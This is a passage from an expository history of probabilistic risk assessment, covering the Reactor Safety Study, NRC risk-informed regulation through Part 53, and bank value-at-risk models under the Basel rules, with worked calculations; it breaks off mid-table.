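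American power reactors had not operated long enough to provide failure rates for most components, so the team used data on pumps, valves and similar parts from coal- and oil-fired power stations and chemical plants. For most components the highest plausible failure rate was 10 or 100 times the lowest. The team gave each rate a probability distribution, then used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from the distributions, to estimate how uncertain the failure probability of a whole system was.

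For some common-cause failures the team had neither data nor a shared part to point to. It then calculated one probability on the assumption that the components were independent and another on the assumption that they always failed together, and took the geometric mean. For the two pumps above, this "square root method" gives

√(1/10,000 × 1/100) = 1/1,000

This is the same as assuming that when the emergency pump fails, the backup also fails a tenth of the time. That figure comes from averaging two extremes and isn't based on any evidence about pumps.

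The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975 and that October published the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400 after its report number. The study estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. The team thought its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five either way. Applying that factor to the core-melt estimate gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year.

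The central estimate was 50 times the one-in-a-million figure that many in the field had taken for granted. The likely causes were also a surprise. The AEC's rules had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, events such as a loss of outside power, and mistakes by operators and maintenance crews contributed more to the risk.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that the consequences of a core melt would be milder than expected. The most likely kind would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant, because a meltdown is disastrous only if a large release coincides with bad weather and many people downwind. The study's worst case was 3,300 early deaths, with a chance of about one in a billion per reactor-year.

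### Reactors and meteors

Few people read the full report, which had eleven appendices, but many read its twelve-page executive summary, which compared reactors with more familiar dangers. According to the summary, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 Americans in any year as a meteor was. Fires, explosions, air crashes and the like were about 10,000 times as likely as reactors to kill large numbers of people. The summary gave someone living near a reactor one chance in 5 billion of dying in a reactor accident in a given year, and one in 4,000 of dying in a car accident. Wellock traces these comparisons to Ramey, who saw their value for public relations. The AEC's last chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

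One weakness of the comparisons was that they put very different kinds of numbers side by side. The odds of a poker hand can be calculated exactly, and air crashes are common enough to count, but the reactor figures came from long chains of estimates about an accident that had never happened in an American power plant.

The graphs also left out nearly all the deaths, because they counted only people who would die within about a year. By the study's own figures, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would kill fewer than ten people in that time. It would also cause up to 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades, which could add up to thousands. The summary did report the cancers in a separate table, beside the 17,000 that the same population would get each year anyway, and a footnote explained why the graphs omitted them.

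The study also did not judge whether nuclear risks were acceptable, because it treated this as a question for society at large. The NRC was less careful in its press release, where it called the report "a soundly based and impressive work" and said that the risk was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks.

### The Lewis review

Critics thought the NRC was treating a shaky calculation as proof. The Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the study at book length in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). There were doubts inside the NRC too. In a May 1975 memo, five months before the study was published, Hanauer concluded that "probabilistic numbers 'prove' nothing" (quoted in Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, 2017). That March, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had cost the operators control of several systems at once. Opponents of nuclear power could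 also point to NASA's retreat from fault trees.

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty and asked for a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. The group included both past critics and past defenders of the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues' *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) endorsed the Reactor Safety Study's method but harshly criticized how the study had applied it. The reviewers found event and fault trees "sound" and wanted the NRC to use them more widely and faster. But they thought the error bounds on the study's probabilities were "greatly understated," mainly because the study had thin data, could not quantify common-cause failures, and sometimes used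 statistical methods that were wrong. They were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

The reviewers could not tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low, because the estimate had errors in both directions and nobody could say how far they cancelled out. Poor treatment of common causes probably made it too low. But the team had also given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as operators had done at Browns Ferry, and had often chosen cautious values where it was unsure, both of which tended to make the estimate too high.

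Some of the difficulties affect any study of this kind. A large plant has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first fault to a final outcome, so analysts have to leave most of them out and can never prove that they kept the right ones. Each branch also allows only a yes or a no, but a valve may leak a little and a fire may be small or large.

One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone established. Large American power reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate were 1 in 100 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be e^(−3), or about 5%, so the record ruled out rates much above 1 in 100 and little else. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and the only support for that difference was its analysis using event trees and fault trees.

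In their September 1978 review, Lewis and colleagues described part of the NRC's staff as defensive, at worst with a "siege mentality," though they conceded that the staff had to deal with irrational attacks as well as rational ones. Their more serious criticism was that the NRC had made little use of the study's findings. Small leaks, loss-of-power events and human error were important contributors to the risk, but the NRC had not given them the priority they deserved in its research or rules.

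### The withdrawal

On January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted the review's findings. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary, conceded that peer review had been inadequate, and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. In the same statement, it supported "the extended use" of probabilistic risk assessment in its decisions.

The same day, Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told the staff not to use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision. The staff could still use the probabilities to compare one design or requirement with another if they took the criticisms into account. Anyone who requested the study would now also get the review.

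The staff had already surveyed how much they depended on the study and found more than a hundred uses. Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer with the same surname as the review chairman, sent the results and the policy statement to the parties in a licensing case. The staff had relied on the study's absolute risk figures in only two of the uses, and only three needed another look. Mostly they had borrowed its techniques or cited it to support conclusions they had reached in other ways, so its role was advisory at most and sometimes only symbolic.

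One of the three doubtful cases shows how such support worked. Epler had raised the possibility of a plant losing both of its battery-backed power supplies. In 1977 the staff calculated a one in 200 million chance per year that the two supplies would fail independently and the core would melt. They found that this was a tiny fraction of the study's total for all core melts and called such an accident "so unlikely as to be incredible." They rated a common-cause failure of both supplies as up to 100 times more likely, but still negligible. The survey recommended checking whether that calculation had used the square root method.

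Formally, the NRC had restricted use of the study's numbers but kept its method. It told a correspondent who had misgivings about the study's methods that it had accepted the review but not withdrawn its support for the study. Few people understood the decision that way. The New York Times ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study." On public television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* told viewers that some of the government's reassurance about nuclear safety had been unfounded. Within days, Commissioner Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, urged his colleagues to explain publicly on what basis the NRC was licensing reactors.

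Tom Murley, who helped organize the study and later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff." The NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, describes risk assessment at the agency as dead "for two months."

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, cooling pumps at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped working. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing heat. The backup pumps supplied no water because of an earlier maintenance error. Pressure rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let the reactor's cooling water escape. The operators did not know this, because their instruments indicated that the valve had closed. About an hour later the remaining water began to boil and the main coolant pumps started to vibrate, so the operators switched them off. The fuel soon began to melt.

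The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error. The Reactor Safety Study had examined different reactors and had not predicted this particular accident, but it had identified accidents of this kind as important at a time when the rules emphasized breaks in large pipes. Reviewers of the study had accused the NRC of neglecting such accidents. Commissions that investigated Three Mile Island called for more risk assessment, and the NRC started research on fires, earthquakes and human error, where the study had been weakest. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing risk assessment as important for licensing reviews and for setting research priorities, and in 1986 the agency adopted numerical safety goals.

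The accident at Three Mile Island supported the Reactor Safety Study's ranking of dangers better than its estimate that the chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the probability of a melt within about 300 reactor-years was 1.5%. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, it was 7%. A single accident cannot settle the true rate, but this one was a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low or, as the reviewers thought, that the range was too narrow. The study had also said that a core melt would probably not expose the public to a significant dose of radiation, and this partial melt did not.

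### The method or the reassurance

One reading of this history is that the method failed. The AEC had asked for the probability of a disaster, and after three years and $4 million the NRC had a figure it did not consider reliable. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the problem went beyond one study. In 1982 the NRC published estimates of how close 52 incidents from the previous decade had come to damaging a reactor core, and the industry made its own estimates for the same incidents. The two sets of estimates agreed on Three Mile Island, where the core had melted. For the other nine of the ten most serious incidents, the industry's figure was less than 7% of the NRC's, and for the Browns Ferry fire it was less than 1%. A figure can't show that a plant is safe if two groups can use the same kind of analysis on the same incident and differ by a factor of 100,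 with the lower figure always coming from the group that benefits from it.

The other reading is that the method worked and its use as public reassurance failed. The public and Congress objected mostly to material in the executive summary, which Lewis told the NRC was a public statement that reactors were safe rather than a real summary. The engineering held up much better. The study found that a problem with check valves was the largest single contributor to risk at Surry's type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. Rasmussen's team also deserves credit for reporting a probability 50 times higher than its sponsors expected, which NASA's managers were unwilling to do for the shuttle.

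The second reading explains the withdrawal better, since the NRC disowned the summary and the overall figure but told its staff to keep comparing risks. But the first is right about absolute probabilities. Comparing two designs is easier because many errors affect both and partly cancel out. An overall probability of meltdown is affected by all of those errors and by every accident that the analysts left out. The AEC had paid mainly for the overall probability because it needed that figure to answer WASH-740.

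For three years before the Reactor Safety Study was discredited, the NRC officially regarded it as sound, yet gave small leaks and operator error less attention than the study called for. The study's reassuring estimate of total risk required no action, but acting on its list of weak points would have meant new research, new rules and an admission that the old rules had concentrated on the wrong accident.

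## 1979–2026: Nuclear regulators bring risk numbers back as one input among several

After Three Mile Island, nobody could use probabilistic risk assessment to argue that American reactors didn't melt down. In the NRC's short history of the Reactor Safety Study, Wellock suggests that this helped the method, because engineers no longer had to prove that nuclear power was the safest of all technologies and could use risk assessment to make particular plants safer.

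Some of the first plant-specific studies covered Zion, near Chicago, and Indian Point, near New York City, where an accident would threaten millions of people. The studies found that fires and earthquakes could matter as much as failing pumps and valves. Other owners had a more commercial motive. Consumers Power used a study of its small Big Rock Point reactor in Michigan to argue that some upgrades the NRC wanted after Three Mile Island would do little for a plant like that. In 1988 the NRC asked every owner to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The owners sent in 75 studies covering 108 reactors, and nearly all the studies used PRA.

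### One-tenth of one percent

By then the NRC had also set targets for risk. Its 1986 safety goals begin with the principle that living near a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to life and health. Two "quantitative health objectives" express this in numbers. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of being killed quickly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of being killed by all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

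Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the objectives come to

0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ early deaths per person per year

0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ cancer deaths per person per year

To compare a plant with these figures, an analyst has to estimate how an accident would affect people nearby, taking into account the weather and the evacuation. Few owners did that, so the NRC also adopted two figures that are easier to calculate. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release, meaning one that escapes before people nearby can leave, less than once in 100,000.

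A 2007 NRC study used pessimistic results for the Surry plant in Virginia to relate these figures to the health objectives. In those results, someone within a mile of the plant had about a 3% chance of an early death if there was a large early release. Someone within ten miles had about a 0.4% chance of a fatal cancer if the core melted with the containment open.

10⁻⁵ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is below 5 × 10⁻⁷

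10⁻⁴ × 0.004 = 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is below 2 × 10⁻⁶

A plant that meets the core damage figure therefore keeps cancer risk at or below one fifth of the objective's limit. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the same figure would still allow one core melt per century on average.

The objectives cover only deaths, so an accident like the one at Fukushima would hardly count under either one. That accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes and contaminated a large area, but radiation killed few people, if any.

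### Asking experts about meltdowns

Analysts could learn from operating records how often pumps fail, but not how a containment behaves when molten fuel bursts out of the reactor vessel under pressure. The NRC relied on expert elicitation for questions like that. Reviewers of a 1987 draft of NUREG-1150, the agency's next big risk study, complained that the researchers had collected opinions too informally and from too narrow a group. The NRC had the work redone before it published the final version in 1990.

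The second attempt followed a fixed procedure. The researchers chose the questions that most affected the results and recruited specialists from industry, universities and national laboratories. The specialists learned to express their beliefs as probabilities, had time to study the evidence, and then met to discuss it. Afterward, each specialist separately gave a probability distribution with reasons, and the researchers averaged the distributions with equal weights.

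The choice of average matters when experts disagree. Suppose three experts put the chance of an early containment failure at 1%, 5% and 60%. The ordinary average is 22%. The geometric mean, which the Reactor Safety Study had used in its square root method, is less than 7%. An ordinary average with equal weights therefore lets one worried expert raise the result substantially, though it also gives an eccentric a lot of influence.

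NUREG-1150 covered five plants. For Surry, it estimated an average core damage frequency of about 4 in 100,000 per year, excluding fires and earthquakes, with a 90% range of about 0.7 to 13 in 100,000. The top of that range is above the NRC's benchmark of 10 in 100,000, so even this much more careful study could not show with confidence that Surry met it.

### Judging a change to a plant

In 1995 the NRC issued a policy statement in favor of wider use of PRA, with three conditions. The methods and data had to be good enough, PRA had to complement the agency's deterministic approach, and it had to support "defense in depth" (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement*, 2006).

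Under the deterministic approach, the NRC prescribes a list of accidents, and the owner uses cautious calculations to show that the plant can cope with each one. This approach quantifies the consequences of an accident but describes its likelihood mostly in words. Defense in depth means never relying on a single layer of protection. The fuel pellet, the metal tube around it, the coolant piping and the containment each hold back radioactivity if another layer fails.

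Regulatory Guide 1.174, from 1998, put the policy into practice. It deals with owners who want to change something in their license, such as how often they test a pump. The owner calculates how much the change would increase the core damage frequency, and the NRC staff look at the size of the increase:

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | How the staff treat the request |
|---|---|
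| Less than 1 in a million | They normally consider it even if nobody has calculated the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | They consider it if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | They normally don't consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times stricter, applies to large early releases.

Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every five years. An emergency pump should then start, and if it doesn't, the operators have a fallback that fails 1 time in 500. The pump stands idle between tests, and hidden faults develop at a rate of 1% a month. On average, a fault has existed for half the test interval by the time a test finds it, so the chance that the pump is broken when the reactor needs it is

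fault rate × test interval / 2

With monthly tests this is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. The owner wants to test every three months, which would raise it to 0.01 × 3 / 2 = 0.015. The core damage frequency from this sequence is then

Monthly tests: 0.2 × 0.005 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

Quarterly tests: 0.2 × 0.015 × 0.002 = 6 × 10⁻⁶

The increase is 4 in a million, which falls in the middle row. If the plant's total is 40 in a million, it would rise to 44, still well under the limit of 100 in a million, and the staff would consider the request. If 1 in 50 of these melts led to a large early release, the frequency of such releases would rise by 8 in 100 million, which is "very small" on the stricter scale. The owner could also cancel out the increase by making the fallback three times as reliable.

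Working with the difference mostly cancels out omissions that affect the calculation equally before and after the change, such as a kind of earthquake the analyst forgot. But it doesn't cancel out a forgotten connection between the pump and the fallback. If one hidden fault in 20 disabled both, the increase would be about 1 in 10,000 rather than 4 in a million, and the staff would normally turn the owner down.

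Passing the numerical test is only one of the guide's five conditions. The change must also comply with the regulations or come with a request for an exemption, preserve defense in depth, and leave enough safety margin, and the owner must monitor its effects. NRC officials call this "risk-informed" regulation. Under "risk-based" regulation, which the commission has rejected, the regulator would decide on the calculated number alone. In the example, a risk-based regulator would approve quarterly tests once the owner had met the limits, but a risk-informed one could still refuse if the pump had a poor repair record or the fallback relied on one tired operator.

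### Why it lasted

Plant owners probably kept paying for PRA mainly because it offered relief from costly requirements. An approved change could save money every year by cutting the number of tests or letting a crew repair equipment while the reactor was running. *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* (Behr 2021), an interview with Wellock about his history of reactor safety, describes PRA as a cost-effective way to set priorities instead of piling one safety system on another. The savings also created a bias, because owners decide which changes to request and have the most reason to produce a number when they expect it to support looser rules.

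The NRC also kept asking for risk numbers. Since 2000, it has rated many of the problems its inspectors find by how much they increase the core damage frequency. The ratings run from green, for an increase of less than 1 in a million, to red, for more than 1 in 10,000. Worse colors bring more inspections, and an owner without a good model of the plant is in a weak position to dispute a rating. This rating system is closer to a binding use of risk numbers than anything in Regulatory Guide 1.174, although inspectors and managers still argue over the inputs.

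Trained staff and operating data helped too, but they largely resulted from the NRC's demands. After the 1988 request, almost every plant owner had a risk model and people who understood it. By the mid-1990s American reactors had run for some 2,000 reactor-years, so analysts could use failure records from nuclear plants instead of borrowing them from coal-fired power stations, as Rasmussen's team had done. The Pentagon's intelligence analysts in the 1970s also had training courses, but no outside authority required them to use percentages, and the practice depended on a few officials who soon left.

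The Inspector General's history also shows how limited the change was. By 2006 the NRC had not revised its 1995 policy, which stressed the importance of PRA for understanding risk but never defined risk. The kind of PRA that officials used most often in decisions did not analyze what would happen after core damage. A contractor who evaluated the agency's own models deliberately compared them with ordinary good practice in the industry rather than with the most advanced methods.

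Risk-informed decisions could also go badly wrong. In late 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run about six weeks past the staff's proposed deadline for a crack inspection, partly because of a risk estimate. During the inspection in 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the pressure. The estimate had covered cracked tubes but not corrosion of the lid.

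After Fukushima, some officials wanted to extend the approach from individual decisions to the rules as a whole. In 2012 a task force led by Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, proposed a risk management framework in a report, NUREG-2150. The framework would have systematically combined risk assessment and defense in depth across everything the agency regulates. The commission did not adopt it and kept its mix of older deterministic rules and newer risk-informed ones.

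### Can anyone check the probabilities?

John Downer, a sociologist, and M. V. Ramana, a physicist, argue in *Empires Built on Sand* (2021) that nobody can know the failure probabilities that regulators attribute to reactors. No test of a reactor or an airliner could run long enough to confirm such probabilities. Engineers can learn about airliners from an enormous number of flights, because manufacturers build thousands of them and change the designs slowly, but reactors are few and differ from one another. A calculation also cannot show that analysts have thought of every important accident. Downer and Ramana conclude that governments should not make policy as if these figures showed that a catastrophe is negligibly unlikely.

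Romney Duffey made a narrower version of this objection in comments to the NRC on its new licensing rule for advanced reactors. Duffey argued that dividing accidents by frequency is arbitrary, because low frequencies cannot be verified outside human experience. The NRC (2026) replied that its categories came from a well-established method it had already endorsed, which does not explain how anyone could verify the frequencies.

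In *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004), Apostolakis conceded that the method handled some things poorly, including software failures, an organization's safety culture and some human errors. But he argued that decisions should never rest on the results alone, and that critics often attacked this use even though practitioners didn't defend it. He thought the main benefit was that analysts examine thousands of possible accidents, see which ones matter most, and expose their assumptions to reviewers. An engineer who relies on judgment alone also makes assumptions about what can go wrong, but these are harder for others to inspect.

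Experience has narrowed the dispute somewhat. Since 1979 American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another core melt. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be e^(−4.5), or about 1%. When von Hippel considered this question in 1978, the record could rule out only rates much above 1 in 100. But the chance is 64% at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and 96% at 1 in 100,000. The record is only 1.5 times as likely under the second rate as under the first, so it barely helps to tell them apart. (It also treats about a hundred different reactors as if they were the same.)

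Downer and Ramana therefore seem right that the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 still depends on models. Apostolakis's defense works well for ranking a plant's weak points or comparing two test schedules. It works less well for the middle row of Regulatory Guide 1.174, where the owner has to show that the plant's total is below that same benchmark, so the absolute figure helps decide whether a request goes forward. Wellock thinks PRA can make accident risk knowable, but he quotes an NRC official who called each risk assessment a "statement of optimism."

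### Britain draws two lines

British regulators have been more willing to say what level of risk is too high. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear safety, published its views on tolerable risk in 1988 and revised them in 1992. Under this guidance, a member of the public's annual risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, except in extraordinary circumstances, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

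Between the two lines, an owner has a legal duty to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable." This means paying for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, suppose that 10,000 people near a plant each have a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and that a new valve would halve it. Over 40 years the valve would prevent

10,000 × 0.000005 × 40 = 2 deaths

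If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve's benefit is £4 million. An owner would probably have to install it if it cost £8 million, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, but could refuse if it cost £100 million.

The upper British line is 50 times as high as the American cancer objective and 200 times as high as the one for early deaths, but the two countries use these numbers differently, so the gap does not by itself show that Britain is more lenient. The British line marks a risk that regulators would normally refuse to tolerate, and a plant just below it still has to spend money on improvements. The American objectives describe what the NRC hopes its regulations as a whole will achieve, so a plant that misses them does not automatically break any rule.

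### Part 53

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing rule that would suit reactors of any type. The older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other reactors had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for their designs. The new rule, Part 53 of the federal regulations, took effect on April 29, 2026, but applicants can still use the older rules instead (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

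The NRC staff's draft would have turned the 0.1% objectives into a requirement. In *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*, Commissioner Caputo deleted the paragraph because it set "risk-based limits." Caputo pointed out that under the 1995 policy, the safety goals apply to reactors in general, not to particular plants. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, adds a practical objection in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* that the health effects in question are too small to measure.

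Compliance with the objective can't be measured. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 200 of them die of cancer each year anyway, and the objective would allow the plant to add 0.2 deaths a year. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit can't be measured either, but regulators use it as a standard for calculations at the design stage. Such a limit can still constrain a design, provided that the regulator and the manufacturer agree on how to calculate the risk.

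In March 2024 the commissioners rejected the staff's proposal. Their decision, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2024), requires each applicant to propose its own measure of the plant's total risk and explain the calculation. Approval of the measure does not by itself mean that the plant is safe enough, and the owner doesn't have to demonstrate compliance day to day. The final text, in eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*, contains no number and calls for "comprehensive risk metrics" that meet objectives "acceptable to" the NRC.

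Part 53 does include a reference radiation dose for the accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. It is 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in 80 years. But this figure concerns the size of an accident's consequences, not their likelihood, and the NRC describes it as a design tool rather than an acceptable dose.

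The agency received 915 separate comments on the rule, and they conflicted. One person wanted the health objectives back in, and another asked for an "actual number set" for acceptable risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists worried that such a vague requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Others thought inventing a measure of risk was an unreasonable burden for a single applicant, since the NRC had needed years of research and consultation to develop its own. The NRC answered that applicants may use the health objectives but don't have to. It also pointed out that core damage frequency has no clear meaning for some designs, such as reactors whose fuel is already dissolved in molten salt.

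So under Part 53, developers and the NRC settle the numbers one application at a time. This gives developers flexibility, but also a reason to propose the measure that best suits their design, and NRC staff will have to judge it with little experience of such reactors. In 2021 Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chairman, told a conference that "where data is missing, there must be defense in depth." Part 53 still requires defense in depth, but it doesn't always require a PRA. The analysis requirements, as published in the eCFR, also allow other systematic evaluations of risk, or a combination.

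### The 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), blames the agency for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard to the cost. It sets an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor and calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds," where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks." It mentions neither PRA nor the safety goals. The word "credible" recalls the 1950s, when experts decided which accidents were credible without calculating how likely they were. How the NRC writes the new thresholds will determine whether they work that way or more like the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

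The order also directs the NRC to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Analysts use that assumption to estimate cancer deaths far from an accident, where many people each receive a small dose. If the NRC instead treated doses below some level as harmless, the calculated risk of a plant could fall without any change to the plant.

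By the autumn of 2026 the NRC had started several dozen rulemakings under the order. According to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), one proposal would broadly overhaul the rules for both existing and new plants and introduce more risk-informed approaches. In October the agency finished a rule that lets developers support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that developers must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The test data could partly make up for the lack of operating experience that makes probabilities for new reactors so uncertain.

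Other changes could weaken the checks on those probabilities. In November the NRC announced a narrower role for its independent advisory committee of reactor experts, which would concentrate on new designs and other matters important to safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) links this change to the order's deadlines. The overhaul would also reduce what plants must report about non-emergency events, according to Martucci's *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (2026). Much of the data for a PRA comes from small failures, so fewer reports might leave analysts with less evidence for their estimates of large ones.

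## 1994–2026: Banks adopt risk models and supervisors then restrict them

The NRC refused to let a calculated risk decide a licensing case by itself, but in 1996 bank supervisors allowed large banks to estimate their trading risk with their own models, and the estimate determined how much capital each bank needed. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, who bear losses before depositors do. It costs more than borrowed money, so a bank with a lower risk estimate could expect a higher profit.

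Banks developed value at risk (VaR) for their own use. It estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. Dennis Weatherstone, J.P. Morgan's chairman, wanted one figure every afternoon for how much the bank might lose by the next day. In 1994 the bank began giving away its method and market data under the name RiskMetrics.

### One day in a hundred

Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares, and their value has a daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily changes) of 1%. If the changes follow a normal distribution around zero, the loss exceeds 2.33 standard deviations on 1 day in 100:

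One-day VaR = 2.33 × 0.01 × $100 million = $2.33 million

Supervisors wanted banks to have enough capital for ten bad trading days, because a bank can't sell everything overnight. If each day's change is independent of the one before, volatility grows with the square root of time:

Ten-day VaR = √10 × $2.33 million = $7.4 million

A large bank's trading book has thousands of positions, and its VaR depends heavily on how far they move together. Suppose the $100 million consists of two holdings of $50 million, each with a volatility of 1.2%, or $0.6 million a day. If ρ is the correlation between them, then in millions of dollars

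One-day VaR = 2.33 × √(0.6² + 0.6² + 2 × ρ × 0.6 × 0.6)

This gives $2.0 million if the holdings move independently (ρ = 0), $2.3 million if ρ is 0.4, and $2.8 million if they move in step (ρ = 1). The correlation during a crisis matters most and is the hardest to estimate from calm years. Samuelson (2011) points out in *Why risk analysis fails* that people who normally act independently all want to sell at once in a crisis.

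A bank also has to decide how much past data to use when it estimates volatility. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) reports that most banks used between one and three years. A long period makes the model slow to react to changes in volatility. If volatility doubles from 1% to 2% and the bank keeps using the old figure, its losses will exceed VaR on about 12% of days, or 30 times a year instead of two or three, even if it reports its risk honestly.

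### The 1996 rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the main financial centers, writes standards that its members turn into national law. Its first agreement, in 1988, used fixed weights. A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, $4 for every $100 of mortgages and nothing for a rich country's government bonds.

In 1993 the committee proposed similarly simple rules for trading. Large banks objected that these gave too little credit for positions that offset one another, and that their own models did this better. In 1996 the committee agreed to let a bank use its own VaR if its supervisor approved the model. The bank then needed capital equal to the larger of

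yesterday's ten-day VaR, and

k × the average ten-day VaR over the past 60 days

The multiplier k starts at 3, to leave a margin for whatever the model misses. If the $100 million portfolio stays the same, its charge is 3 × $7.4 million, or about $22 million. Begley and colleagues calculate from large banks' own reports that the average charge in their sample was about $1.7 billion in 2008. On average, the charge equaled about half of a bank's dividends for that year.

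Supervisors knew that banks had a reason to underreport risk, so they added a check. They count exceptions, the days in the past 250 on which a bank lost more than its one-day VaR, and raise the bank's multiplier if there are too many. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
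| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 11% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% |

A bank in the yellow zone has to convince its supervisor that its model is sound. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes the model is wrong and can make the bank use a stricter standard method instead.

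Even with 250 observations a year, the check can misclassify models in both directions. An accurate model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, while a model whose VaR is exceeded on 2% of days, twice as often as it should be, has a 44% chance of staying in it. But reactor regulators had nothing nearly as good for checking core damage frequencies. An outsider could also see that VaR was binding, because a lower VaR saved the bank money and too many exceptions cost it money.

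### Loans and lawsuits

In 2004 the committee extended the approach to the rest of the bank in a new agreement, Basel II. For loans, a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. The committee's formula used these estimates to calculate the capital needed to cover losses in a year so bad that only 1 in 1,000 would be worse.

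A bank might have $100 million of ordinary company loans, with an average of two and a half years to run, on which it expects to lose 45% in a default. If it puts the probability of default at 1%, the formula requires about $7.4 million of capital. At 0.5%, it requires about $5.6 million. The 1988 agreement would have required $8 million, whoever the borrowers were. Someone who halves the estimated probability therefore cuts the bank's required capital by about a quarter, and it may take years of defaults to show that the estimate was too low.

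Basel II also let banks model operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Banks that did so had to estimate the annual loss they would exceed only once in 1,000 years. A bank with ten years of records has a 99% chance of having seen no year that bad, and still a 90% chance if such years are ten times as common as it thinks. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is hard to check against records for the same reason, but a bank saved money by choosing the lower estimate.

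### The models in the crisis

Begley and colleagues collected VaR figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct model should produce 0.63 exceptions in that time. The average was 0.54, which looks like excellent calibration. But the exceptions were bunched together:

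| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
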